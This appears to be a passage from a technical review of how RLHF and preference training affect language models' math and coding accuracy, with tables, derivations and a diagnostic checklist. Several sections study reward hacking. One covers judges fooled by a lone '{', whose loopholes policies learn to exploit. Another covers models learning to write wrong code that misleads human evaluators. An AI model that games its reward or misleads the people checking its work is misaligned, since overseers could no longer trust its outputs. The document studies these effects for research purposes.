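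The table shows accuracy after PPO. The coding score is the average of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add more tests to HumanEval and MBPP. The last two columns show runs where math and code made up about two-fifths to two-thirds of the prompt pool.

| Reward model | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | Coding, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts | Coding, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 46.0 | 45.1 | 46.0 | 45.1 |
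| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 47.7 | 54.5 | 47.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 46.8 | 50.5 | 43.8 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 47.3 | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 46.1 | 52.0 | 44.9 |

GSM8K accuracy rose in all eight runs. With UltraFeedback data and prompts, the gain was 5 points larger with the 70B reward model than with the 13B one. Adding more preference data, some of it about math, did not help, and with the 70B reward model it reduced the gain by 6.5 points. The more varied data did raise the 13B reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, so choosing the data by that score would have led to the wrong choice.

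The differences between reward models are less certain than they look. All the GSM8K scores in the table are multiples of half a point, which suggests that Ivison and colleagues tested on 200 problems instead of the full 1,319. On 200 problems, the larger reward model's 5-point advantage is a difference of 10 problems, and its standard error is also about 5 points if the scores are treated as independent.

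The largest gain came from prompts that closely matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model, accuracy reached 62%, even though the reward model had no answer key. Training with the 13B UltraFeedback reward model worked less well with these prompts than with UltraFeedback ones. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this reward model scored responses to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately.

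Adding technical prompts also led to the worst result in the paper. When the researchers repeated the recipe with Llama 3 8B and the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, the average score on GSM8K and other reasoning tasks rose from 58.6 to 60.8 with UltraFeedback prompts. With the mixed prompts, it fell to 40.6, and the coding score fell from 56.4 to 48.2. GSM8K accuracy also declined if training continued for too long, even while scores on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval kept improving.

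Ivison and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on the same five preference datasets. PPO raised the coding score on all five, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, while DPO lowered it on three, by up to 6.1 points. The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems when the prompt had no worked examples. Some of the math gain may therefore come from showing more steps, almost the opposite of what happened in NVIDIA's models.

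### Gains that depend on the baseline

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained 7B and 8B models on about 7,500 real user requests, using an 8B reward model. They first fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then applied DPO, PPO or GRPO to two versions of each model, one that wrote a plan before its answer ("thinking") and one that did not. The PPO and GRPO runs used a very weak KL penalty and lasted 120 steps.

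Each cell below gives MATH-500 accuracy without thinking and then with it.

| Starting model | As released | After SFT | After DPO | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 13.0 / 18.8 | 15.6 / 21.2 | 17.6 / 20.4 | 18.8 / 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 60.8 / 63.0 | 63.2 / 64.8 | 61.6 / 66.0 | 65.0 / 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.2 | 28.8 / 40.6 | 36.2 / 43.0 | 40.6 / 41.2 | 50.6 / 45.2 |
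| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.6 | 54.0 / 62.6 | 64.4 / 63.0 | 64.6 / 63.4 | 65.8 / 65.0 |

Accuracy rose from the SFT checkpoint in all 24 runs. Many of the gains are within the noise, since the standard error of a difference on 500 problems can reach 3.2 points. The two Instruct models without thinking gained 7.4 to 21.8 points, which is clearly larger than that error.

However, a developer who started from a released assistant and followed this whole recipe, fine-tuning and then preference training, would usually end up with a model that was worse at math. Fine-tuning cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 74.6% to 54.0% or 62.6%, and no later training brought it above 65.8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended above its original score in only one of six runs. These losses came from the fine-tuning, and the preference training reversed part of them.

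The recovery also suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the models answered more than which problems they could solve. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is unlikely to have learned enough mathematics to go from 28.8% to 50.6% from a few thousand chat requests and a reward model without reference answers.

The gains are unlikely to come from models finishing more of their answers. The thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B used only about 260 tokens for planning on average across the main benchmarks, and GRPO made the model's answers to chat prompts about 170 words longer, with or without thinking. GRPO raised accuracy by 4.2 to 21.8 points in models that didn't plan first, compared with 0.6 to 4.6 points in models that did. The models that didn't plan may have learned to include more of their working in the answer.

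Bhaskar and colleagues also compared chat training with training on verifiable math rewards, starting from the two SFT versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Without thinking, chat training raised MATH-500 accuracy from 13.0% to 18.8%, a gain about two-thirds as large as that from math training, which raised it to 21.5%. With thinking, chat training added 0.6 points and math training added 5.9. Training on chat and math prompts together gave nearly the same math accuracy as training on math alone and kept much of the improvement in chat.

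This study's benchmarks include no programming test. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, accuracy fell in six of the eight GRPO runs, by up to 2.5 points. IFEval scores fell in seven of the eight, which matches NVIDIA's experience.

### Earlier evidence from Anthropic and Salesforce

The idea that RLHF can improve general ability goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Anthropic, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' choices between two replies in open-ended conversations. Small models became much worse at a wide range of tests, and the paper calls these losses "alignment taxes". The 13B and 52B models improved when tested without examples and did about as well as before when the prompt included some. The paper calls such improvements "alignment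 bonuses".

The tests covered general knowledge, science questions and language understanding, but no benchmark was devoted to mathematics. The gain vanished when the prompt included examples, which suggests that RLHF had partly taught the models what kind of answer was expected, something the examples would also have shown them.

In a separate test of coding, Bai and colleagues applied the same conversational RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code, and the models' HumanEval performance improved. They presume that the models became better at following instructions in general. This is early evidence that training with a conversational reward model does not necessarily damage a specialized skill, even one trained beforehand.

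The size threshold in these experiments doesn't apply to newer models. Math accuracy rose from the SFT checkpoint in NVIDIA's 8B models and in the 7B and 8B models in Bhaskar and colleagues' study, all of which are smaller than 13B.

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, describes a method that uses fewer resources. A preference model trained on public data compares new answers from the current policy, DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. The preference model, which reads both answers together, judged 94.7% of RewardBench's reasoning comparisons correctly, against 86.4% for a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same data. Dong and colleagues list HumanEval among the benchmarks on which the final model did well, though that result reflects supervised fine-tuning as well as the preference stage.

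### Conditions that accompany preserved accuracy

Several conditions are more common in the runs that kept or gained accuracy than in those that lost it. These are correlations, and most have exceptions.

- **An early starting point.** NVIDIA, Ivison and colleagues, and Bhaskar and colleagues all measured their gains from an SFT checkpoint. Lai and colleagues, in contrast, started from a finished assistant. High accuracy at the start is not the problem in itself, since NVIDIA's 14B model kept its 81% on AIME 2025.
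- **Scores for the policy's own new answers.** The comparison of PPO and DPO on five datasets is the best evidence for this condition, because the preference data were the same. However, Lai and colleagues also used PPO, and accuracy fell in nearly all their comparisons.
- **A large reward model.** Math accuracy was higher with the 70B and 72B reward models in two separate studies. Yet the 8B reward model that Bhaskar and colleagues used was good enough to raise MATH-500 scores.
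- **Pressure against overlong reasoning.** NVIDIA's length limit covered the reasoning as well as the answer. The length rule in Lai and colleagues' runs covered only the answer.

Technical preferences in the reward model's training data are a weaker explanation for why accuracy held or rose. NVIDIA's reward model was trained on them, but so were four of Lai and colleagues' judges, and Ivison and colleagues found that adding math preferences to a broader mixture did not help.

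NVIDIA and Lai and colleagues both trained 8B models from the Qwen3 family but got opposite results. Their runs differed in the starting checkpoint, the reward model, the prompts and the length rule, and any of these, or a combination, could explain the difference. Running NVIDIA's RLHF stage on the released Qwen3-8B assistant, with the rest of the recipe unchanged, would test whether the starting checkpoint contributed.

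## Finding the cause of a drop

Suppose accuracy on math or code fell during RLHF, and the fall is larger than the noise and persists with a tolerant answer extractor and a higher token limit. There are three likely causes:

- The reward model scored math or code answers during training and preferred wrong ones.
- Training on other prompts disturbed math or coding skills that the reward model never scored.
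- The policy's solutions became shorter, longer or less careful.

These causes can overlap. For example, if the reward model favors short chat answers, the policy may start to write short math solutions too, even if no training prompt involves math. Separating the causes is still useful because they need different remedies. For instance, a reward model that scores math more accurately won't help if training gives it no math to score.

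### Wrong answers with high scores

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes four answers to one math problem, and the reward model's scores depend mostly on presentation:

| Answer | Result | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Correct | 1.0 | −1.2 |
| Plain | Correct | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Polished | Wrong | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| Polished | Correct | 2.2 | +1.2 |

The mean score is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.51. The update makes the wrong answer more likely and two correct answers less likely, even though a correct answer has the highest score. If the four answers were equally likely before the update, and the update multiplies each one's probability by $e^{A/2}$, where $A$ is its advantage, accuracy on this problem falls from 75% to 67%.

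More generally, let a small update multiply each answer's probability by $e^{\eta A}$. The change in accuracy on the problem is then approximately

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,\rho\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers in the group and $\rho$ is the correlation between score and correctness within it. In the example $\rho$ is −0.45, so accuracy falls.

The same reward model can raise accuracy if the policy's answers are different. Suppose another policy polishes everything it writes, and the reward model scores its two correct answers 2.2 and 2.3 and its two wrong ones 1.9 and 2.0. The correlation is now +0.95. The correct answers get advantages of about +0.6 and +1.3, and the wrong ones −1.3 and −0.6. The scores differ by at most 0.4, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so these differences have as much effect as the large ones in the first group.

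The loss in the first example could therefore be temporary. As plain answers become rare, most comparisons are between polished answers, in which the correct one scores higher. If the updates keep multiplying probabilities in the same way, accuracy falls to about 65% and then rises. But on a harder problem, for which the policy never writes a polished correct answer, polished wrong answers would eventually replace the others.

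You can test for this cause by sampling several answers to each of many held-out problems and scoring them with both the reward model and a checker. For the problems with both right and wrong answers, you then count how often a right answer gets a higher reward score than a wrong answer to the same problem. In the first example, this happens in one of three pairs. A rate of 50% means the reward scores carry no information about correctness, and a lower rate means wrong answers tend to score higher.

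Pooling the answers to all problems would give a misleading correlation between score and correctness. A reward model might score answers to easy problems higher, which would make the correlation positive even if its scores didn't separate right from wrong answers to any single problem. GRPO subtracts each group's mean score, so only score differences between answers to the same problem affect training.

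The count also needs repeating as training proceeds, because over-optimization can begin later. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that surface features can then dominate the score.

### Predicting which flaw training will exploit

A judge can have many flaws that training never exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether developers can predict which flaw training will exploit first. The study used judges that accept or reject a policy's math answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution.

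The researchers measured how often the starting policy produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 answers in each training step to get the expected number of wrongly rewarded answers per step, or *exposure*. For example, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 6.1. One that appears in 1% of answers and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should learn the first pattern sooner.

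The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main GRPO runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only six. For six more runs, the researchers chose pairs of patterns for which exposure and one of the two rates gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems. Other researchers had built that judge from a model with 93.3% accuracy, which the policy exploited in only one of three runs. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

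All the exploitation occurred on problems that the policy rarely solved. On these, the four judges' acceptance rates and GRPO's normalization combined to make each wrongly accepted answer more influential. With eight answers per group and an acceptance rate of $q$, an accepted answer has an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems, which gives advantages of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% on easy problems, where the advantages were 0.7 to 0.8. A developer who checks a reward model only on problems the policy usually solves could therefore miss the flaws that matter most.

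These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, which the researchers had to fine-tune to produce the patterns. Before fine-tuning, the patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The judges also had reference answers, which a general chat reward model lacks. For a chat reward model, a similar calculation would multiply the frequency of a pattern, such as a confident solution with missing steps, by its average advantage. Lyu and colleagues tested the idea only with judges that accept or reject answers.

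### Interference from unrelated training

Training on chat can damage math because both use the same parameters. Let $L_{\text{chat}}$ be the loss that a training step reduces and $L_{\text{math}}$ the model's loss on math problems. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the math loss by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{math}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{math}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{chat}}$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that increases its loss fastest. A step that improves chat also improves math if the two gradients point in similar directions, but makes math worse if they partly oppose each other.

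How much a model forgets depends heavily on where its training answers come from. In on-policy training, which includes PPO and GRPO, the model learns from answers it has just generated. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses answers from people or another model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two approaches by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval. As the model learned the new task, its scores on those benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged with GRPO but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

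Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the fully correct policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence. For example, suppose a policy writes correct solution A 30% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time, and wrong solutions otherwise. Rewarding correct answers moves it toward 75% A and 25% B, which keeps the original ratio and has a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting policy. Fine-tuning on a teacher that always writes B moves it toward 100% B, which is also always correct but has a KL divergence of 2.30.

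In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in larger models. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, then measured the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, which included MATH. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative fall means accuracy improved.

| Model | Trained on | Gain, SFT | Fall elsewhere, SFT | Gain, GRPO | Fall elsewhere, GRPO |
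|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The difference came more from fresh answers than from the KL penalty. GRPO usually caused just as little forgetting without the penalty. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but there was little or none when new answers were collected at the start of each epoch. This may help explain the GSM8K losses in *SimPO*, where the preference pairs for Llama-3-Instruct came from the starting model's own answers and stayed fixed during training. In a direct comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues,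 training with the SimPO loss on fixed answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested how training on math alone affects coding. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 29.7% on LiveCodeBench before this training. Its score rose to 40.6% after GRPO on math problems, but fell to 21.9% or 23.5% after supervised fine-tuning on another model's solutions to the same problems. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning.

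Researchers have not settled why on-policy training causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 for language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 (an $R^2$ of 0.27). In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted almost equally far from the original by another measure, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

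On-policy training does not rule out interference either. In *RL Forgets!*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a series of recent reasoning tasks, and standard reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behavior was very different from anything the policy already did.

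These results may not apply to RLHF, for two further reasons. First, the language-model experiments rewarded correct answers, and a policy that always answers correctly cannot raise its reward any more. A chat reward model's score has no such ceiling, so the policy can keep moving away from its starting point to raise it. Second, most of the training tasks were unlike open-ended chat. Instruction following was the closest, and it produced the largest GRPO loss in the table.

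Interference is therefore more likely to explain a drop after DPO on fixed pairs than a drop after a short PPO or GRPO run. One can test for interference by repeating the training without math and code prompts and checking whether accuracy still falls.

### Shorter, longer or less careful solutions

RLHF is known to change the length of answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of preferences, covering general questions, conversations and technical questions. On general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bins and compared the scores before and after PPO within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained for general questions, compared with 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions. On general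 questions, a reward based on length alone also produced a 56% win rate over the SFT model, compared with 58% for the learned reward model.

These experiments measured preferences, not correctness, but the same method works for accuracy. Let $w_b$ be the share of answers in length bin $b$ and $a_b$ the accuracy of those answers. The change in overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta A = \sum_b \bar w_b\,\Delta a_b + \sum_b \bar a_b\,\Delta w_b$$

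A bar means the average of the values before and after RLHF. The first sum is the change in accuracy at fixed answer lengths, and the second is the change due to a different mix of answer lengths.

For example, suppose 20% of solutions are under 200 tokens before RLHF and 60% are after. If short solutions are right 40% of the time and longer ones 70% of the time both before and after RLHF, overall accuracy falls from 64% to 52%. The whole drop comes from the second sum. If the lengths had stayed the same and accuracy had fallen in both bins, the cause would have to be something other than length.

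Hard problems tend to need long solutions, so a plot of accuracy against length can slope downward even if writing more helps on every problem. Researchers can control for difficulty by sampling many answers to each problem and defining "short" relative to the typical answer length for that problem before training.

The share of unfinished answers needs its own plot. If accuracy falls because the policy's answers are now so long-winded or repetitive that they reach the token limit, unfinished answers should become more common, while accuracy should hold steady on problems that both models always finish.

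A solution can also become less careful without changing length, perhaps because a friendly introduction has replaced a check of the result. It helps to read the solutions to newly failed problems and mark the first error in each. Skipped steps and arithmetic slips suggest less care, while choosing the wrong method is more consistent with a damaged skill.

A stronger test is to ask both models to show every step and check the result. Suppose this raises the "before" model's accuracy from 60% to 62% and the "after" model's from 50% to 61%. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 1 without any training, so the "after" model still has the skill but uses it less by default. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which apparently forgotten abilities came back after a little retraining, and a proposal that a well-chosen prompt can recover them.

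### The diagnosis in order

The cheapest checks use answers sampled from saved checkpoints, so they should come before any new training run.

1. Choose held-out math and coding problems, including some that the policy rarely solves. At each checkpoint, sample several answers per problem and record the reward model's score, the checker's verdict, the length and whether the answer finished.
2. Plot the average score and the accuracy over the course of training, and find where the curves part. The Codeforces curve in *DeepSeek-R1* shows this pattern.
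3. Around that point, count how often right answers outscore wrong answers to the same problem.
4. Split the drop into changes at a given length and changes in the mix of lengths, and check the share of unfinished answers.
5. Train again from the same starting checkpoint without math and code prompts. Replace them with other chat prompts, so that the amount of training stays the same.

The checkpoints need to be close together. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) evaluated Gemma2-2B every tenth of an epoch during PPO. With an unmodified reward, the reward model's score kept rising while the policy's win rate over the SFT model fell. By the end of the epoch, the policy won fewer than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its answers were more than twice as long. A single evaluation at the end would have missed the better earlier checkpoints.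 These tests measured chat quality, so they don't show when math accuracy would begin to fall.

Reward scores on held-out math problems can rise even if the reward model's judgments of math didn't cause the drop, because a policy trained only on chat may also polish its math answers. The rerun in step 5 helps to separate these explanations. If accuracy fell from 60% to 50% in the original run but stays at 60% in the rerun, the math and code prompts were necessary for the drop, as in NVIDIA's early experiment with math prompts. If it falls to 50% again, interference or a habit learned from chat is more likely to be the cause. A fall to 56% would suggest that both contributed, provided the difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs.

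Removing the math and code prompts also removes the KL penalty on them, so accuracy could fall because nothing directly penalizes changes in how the policy answers them. Luo and colleagues point out that the usual KL penalty measures drift only on the current training data, while forgetting depends on drift in earlier tasks. With GRPO, a cleaner rerun keeps these prompts but gives every answer to them the same score. Their advantages are then all zero, so the reward model's preferences no longer affect training on these prompts, but the KL penalty still does. If accuracy holds in this version but falls when the prompts are removed, the penalty on those prompts was probably preventing the drop.

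## Code that persuades readers but fails tests

People miss bugs when they read code, so training a model to satisfy a reward based on their judgments can raise approval without making the code more correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking programmers to judge programs that a model wrote before and after reinforcement learning. They approved more of the programs written after training, although these were hardly more likely to be correct. But the reward came from two simple tests, not from a chat reward model, which limits what the result implies about RLHF with such models.

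### The programming experiment

The problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open code model, on reference solutions, then trained it with PPO on 2,165 problems.

The researchers had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model, so they designed a reward to imitate how people check programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgments, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. Passing all the tests had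 a correlation of only 0.49.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged both models' programs for 250 problems. They had 10 minutes per program, could write tests and run the code, and did not know which model had written it. No student saw the same problem twice. The students rated their confidence that each program was correct on a five-level scale from 0% to 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval.

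Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported a pass rate of about 35% before PPO. They tested the released supervised checkpoint and got a result similar to the original one.

| Measure | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed all tests | About 35% | Barely higher |
| Programs that evaluators approved | – | 14.3 points higher |
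| Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last row covers only problems that both models got wrong, so a change in which problems the model solved cannot explain the increase.

### Correctness, approval and evaluators' errors

In this experiment, correctness did not improve, approval rose, and evaluators made more errors. Only the first finding is about accuracy, though people often merge the three. The other two concern how well people can judge the programs, and they could change even if the model solved the same problems.

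The sample can detect a large change in accuracy but not a small one. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose 200 of the 250 problems because both programs were right or both were wrong. The estimated change in accuracy, reweighted to match the full set, therefore depends on the other 50, on which the models differed. If the models differed on 20% of all problems, the standard error of the change would be up to 2.8 points, so a true gain or loss of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

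A rise in approval could be good news if evaluators had simply become better at recognizing correct programs. The error rate rules this out. Let $A$ be the share of programs that evaluators approve, $E$ the share they misjudge, $C$ the share that are correct, and $W$ the share that are wrong but approved. Evaluators either approve a correct program or misjudge it, so

$$A + E = C + 2W$$

Approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' errors by 14.4. If accuracy stayed the same, the share of programs that were wrong but approved ($W$) must have risen by half the sum of these increases, or about 14 points, so almost all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. Even if accuracy had risen by 2 points, $W$ would have risen by about 13.

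The evidence for the increase in errors is reasonably good but comes from only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors on the trained model's programs, and a paired test across evaluators gave p = 0.049. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort does not explain the increase in errors.

### How the programs changed

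The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, such as nested loops and conditions. Evaluators found them harder to follow, so they relied more on running tests.

The tests evaluators wrote did not reliably catch errors. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed an evaluator's first test, but some from the trained model passed all three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, even though it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The starting model's program was divided into clear parts, which made its error easy to find.

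The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. These changes could mislead a developer who checks a few outputs by hand, because the programs show fewer familiar signs of bad code but still fail on harder inputs.

### What the two-test reward implies

Correct programs always earned the full reward in this experiment because they pass every test, but some wrong programs earned it too. A chat reward model can score a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one, which the two-test reward could not do.

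Suppose 35% of a policy's programs for a problem are correct, another 35% are wrong but pass the two simple tests, and the other 30% fail at least one of them. If training eliminated the failing programs and kept the other two groups equal in size, accuracy would rise to 50%. But on a problem the policy never solves, the same process would leave only wrong programs that pass the simple tests. The policy may then have carried habits from such problems over to others, which could explain why accuracy barely improved overall.

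Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which a program earned a reward only if it passed all the tests. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong programs rose much less than with the two-test reward. So the training method could improve this model when the reward separated correct programs from partly correct ones.

Later descriptions sometimes confuse the two kinds of reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a theoretical analysis of how policies respond to rewards, attributes the unreadable code to the weaknesses of a reward model based on human feedback, but the coding experiment did not use one. The paper's analysis of tied rewards fits the experiment better. If several answers earn the same reward, the reward does not favor the correct one, and a small additional reward can determine which answer the policy prefers. Harder tests would break the tie in favor of correct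 programs.

### The dispute over missing information

Wen and colleagues did use a general chat reward model in the reading comprehension part of the study. They trained it on preferences from Chatbot Arena, then used it to train Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Accuracy did not improve, but evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 points, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

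Chandna and colleagues found from the study's code that neither model received the information it needed. The reward model was given the question, the answer choices and the argument, but not the passage. The policy was given only about the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. In a check they ran with GPT-4o, it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to determine the answer. So the policy had little chance of becoming more accurate, whatever the effect of RLHF.

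The replication first reproduced the original pattern, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. It then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design, a feature of realistic human evaluation. Their first author pointed out that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. The critics answered that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the missing text. The reply is a reasonable defense of studying weak supervision, but it does not support the claim that a standard RLHF pipeline failed to improve accuracy,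 because the policy was also missing most of the text.

However, the critics overstate one of their results. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing information, but when they removed that information again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to random guessing and did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore have been enough to remove the decline in that run, while the large gain required the full passages.

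The objection is weaker for programming. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged denser programs, which would be harder to read. This could explain part of the change in style, and the missing instructions could have held back accuracy. But correctness improved in the control run that rewarded passing all the tests. If that run had the same limits, they cannot fully explain why accuracy stayed flat with the two-test reward.

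Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming runs or any of the human evaluations, so the rise in approval and in evaluators' errors on code still stands, though only for one 7-billion-parameter model, ten evaluators and an artificial reward. The flat pass rate also stands, but only for that reward. The reading-comprehension runs are no longer good evidence that a chat reward model makes answers more convincing without making them more accurate, because a repaired version gave the opposite result for accuracy. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strong this study's evidence for it is.

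### Preference training that improved test results

Training a model on judgments of code can also make its code more correct, even if the judge never runs the code. *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024) contains 10,000 coding instructions, each with four answers from a pool of 14 language models. GPT-3.5 rated the answers on five coding preferences and explained its ratings. After training on this feedback, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct matched the preferences better than some larger models and solved more HumanEval+ problems than before.

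The judge's quality is unlikely to explain the difference from the two-test experiment, even though GPT-3.5 was a fairly weak judge of code and the two simple tests never rejected a correct program. A stronger judge does not guarantee a gain. GPT-4o rated the preference pairs for Tülu 3, and the 8-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score still fell by 2.3 points.

The criteria differed more clearly. The two-test reward gave the same score to every program that passed, however badly it handled other inputs. A judge that rates several qualities can still rank these programs, and its ranking may favor correct code if better-written programs also tend to work. Its ratings would not help identify correct code if all the programs were equally likely to work and differed only in style.

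The most plausible explanation is the share of correct code among the preferred answers. The judge for *CodeUltraFeedback* generally preferred answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to those from open-weight models. At the time, these two were also among the better models at coding, so the preferred answers were probably correct more often than the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* created such a difference deliberately by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's, and coding scores rose for both of its Think models.

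Developers can measure this before training by running tests on both answers in each pair. If a share $a$ of the preferred answers and a share $b$ of the rejected ones pass, then

$$P(\text{only the preferred answer passes}) - P(\text{only the rejected answer passes}) = a - b$$

Suppose 60% of preferred answers and 45% of rejected answers pass the tests. Pairs that favor correct code then outnumber pairs that favor incorrect code by 15% of the dataset. If both pass rates are 60%, the two kinds of pair are equally common, even if the judge's explanations sound expert. A positive difference does not guarantee better accuracy, because DPO can still make correct solutions less likely. If the difference is near zero, a gain in correctness would be hard to attribute to the judge's preferences.

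In newer models, test accuracy can also either rise or fall as perceived quality improves. Arena-Hard scores rose sharply in both *R-Align* and *Nemotron-Cascade*, but LiveCodeBench accuracy mostly fell in *R-Align* and rose in *Nemotron-Cascade*. Arena-Hard rates whole answers, so these results do not isolate the effect of clearer code or better explanations.

Researchers could make a more direct comparison by having readers rate the explanation and readability of programs without knowing the test results or which model wrote each program. The researchers would then average the ratings separately for passing and failing programs. If RLHF raises both averages equally and the pass rate stays the same, the code has become more pleasant to read but no more reliable. If ratings rise mainly for failing programs, readers will also find it harder to tell which programs work.

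## Setting the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the standard protection against a reward model that scores wrong answers too highly. It discourages good and bad changes alike, so a strong penalty limits both the damage from the reward model's mistakes and the gains from its correct judgments.

### The best policy for a given penalty

For a fixed reward model, the objective has an exact solution, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

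$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

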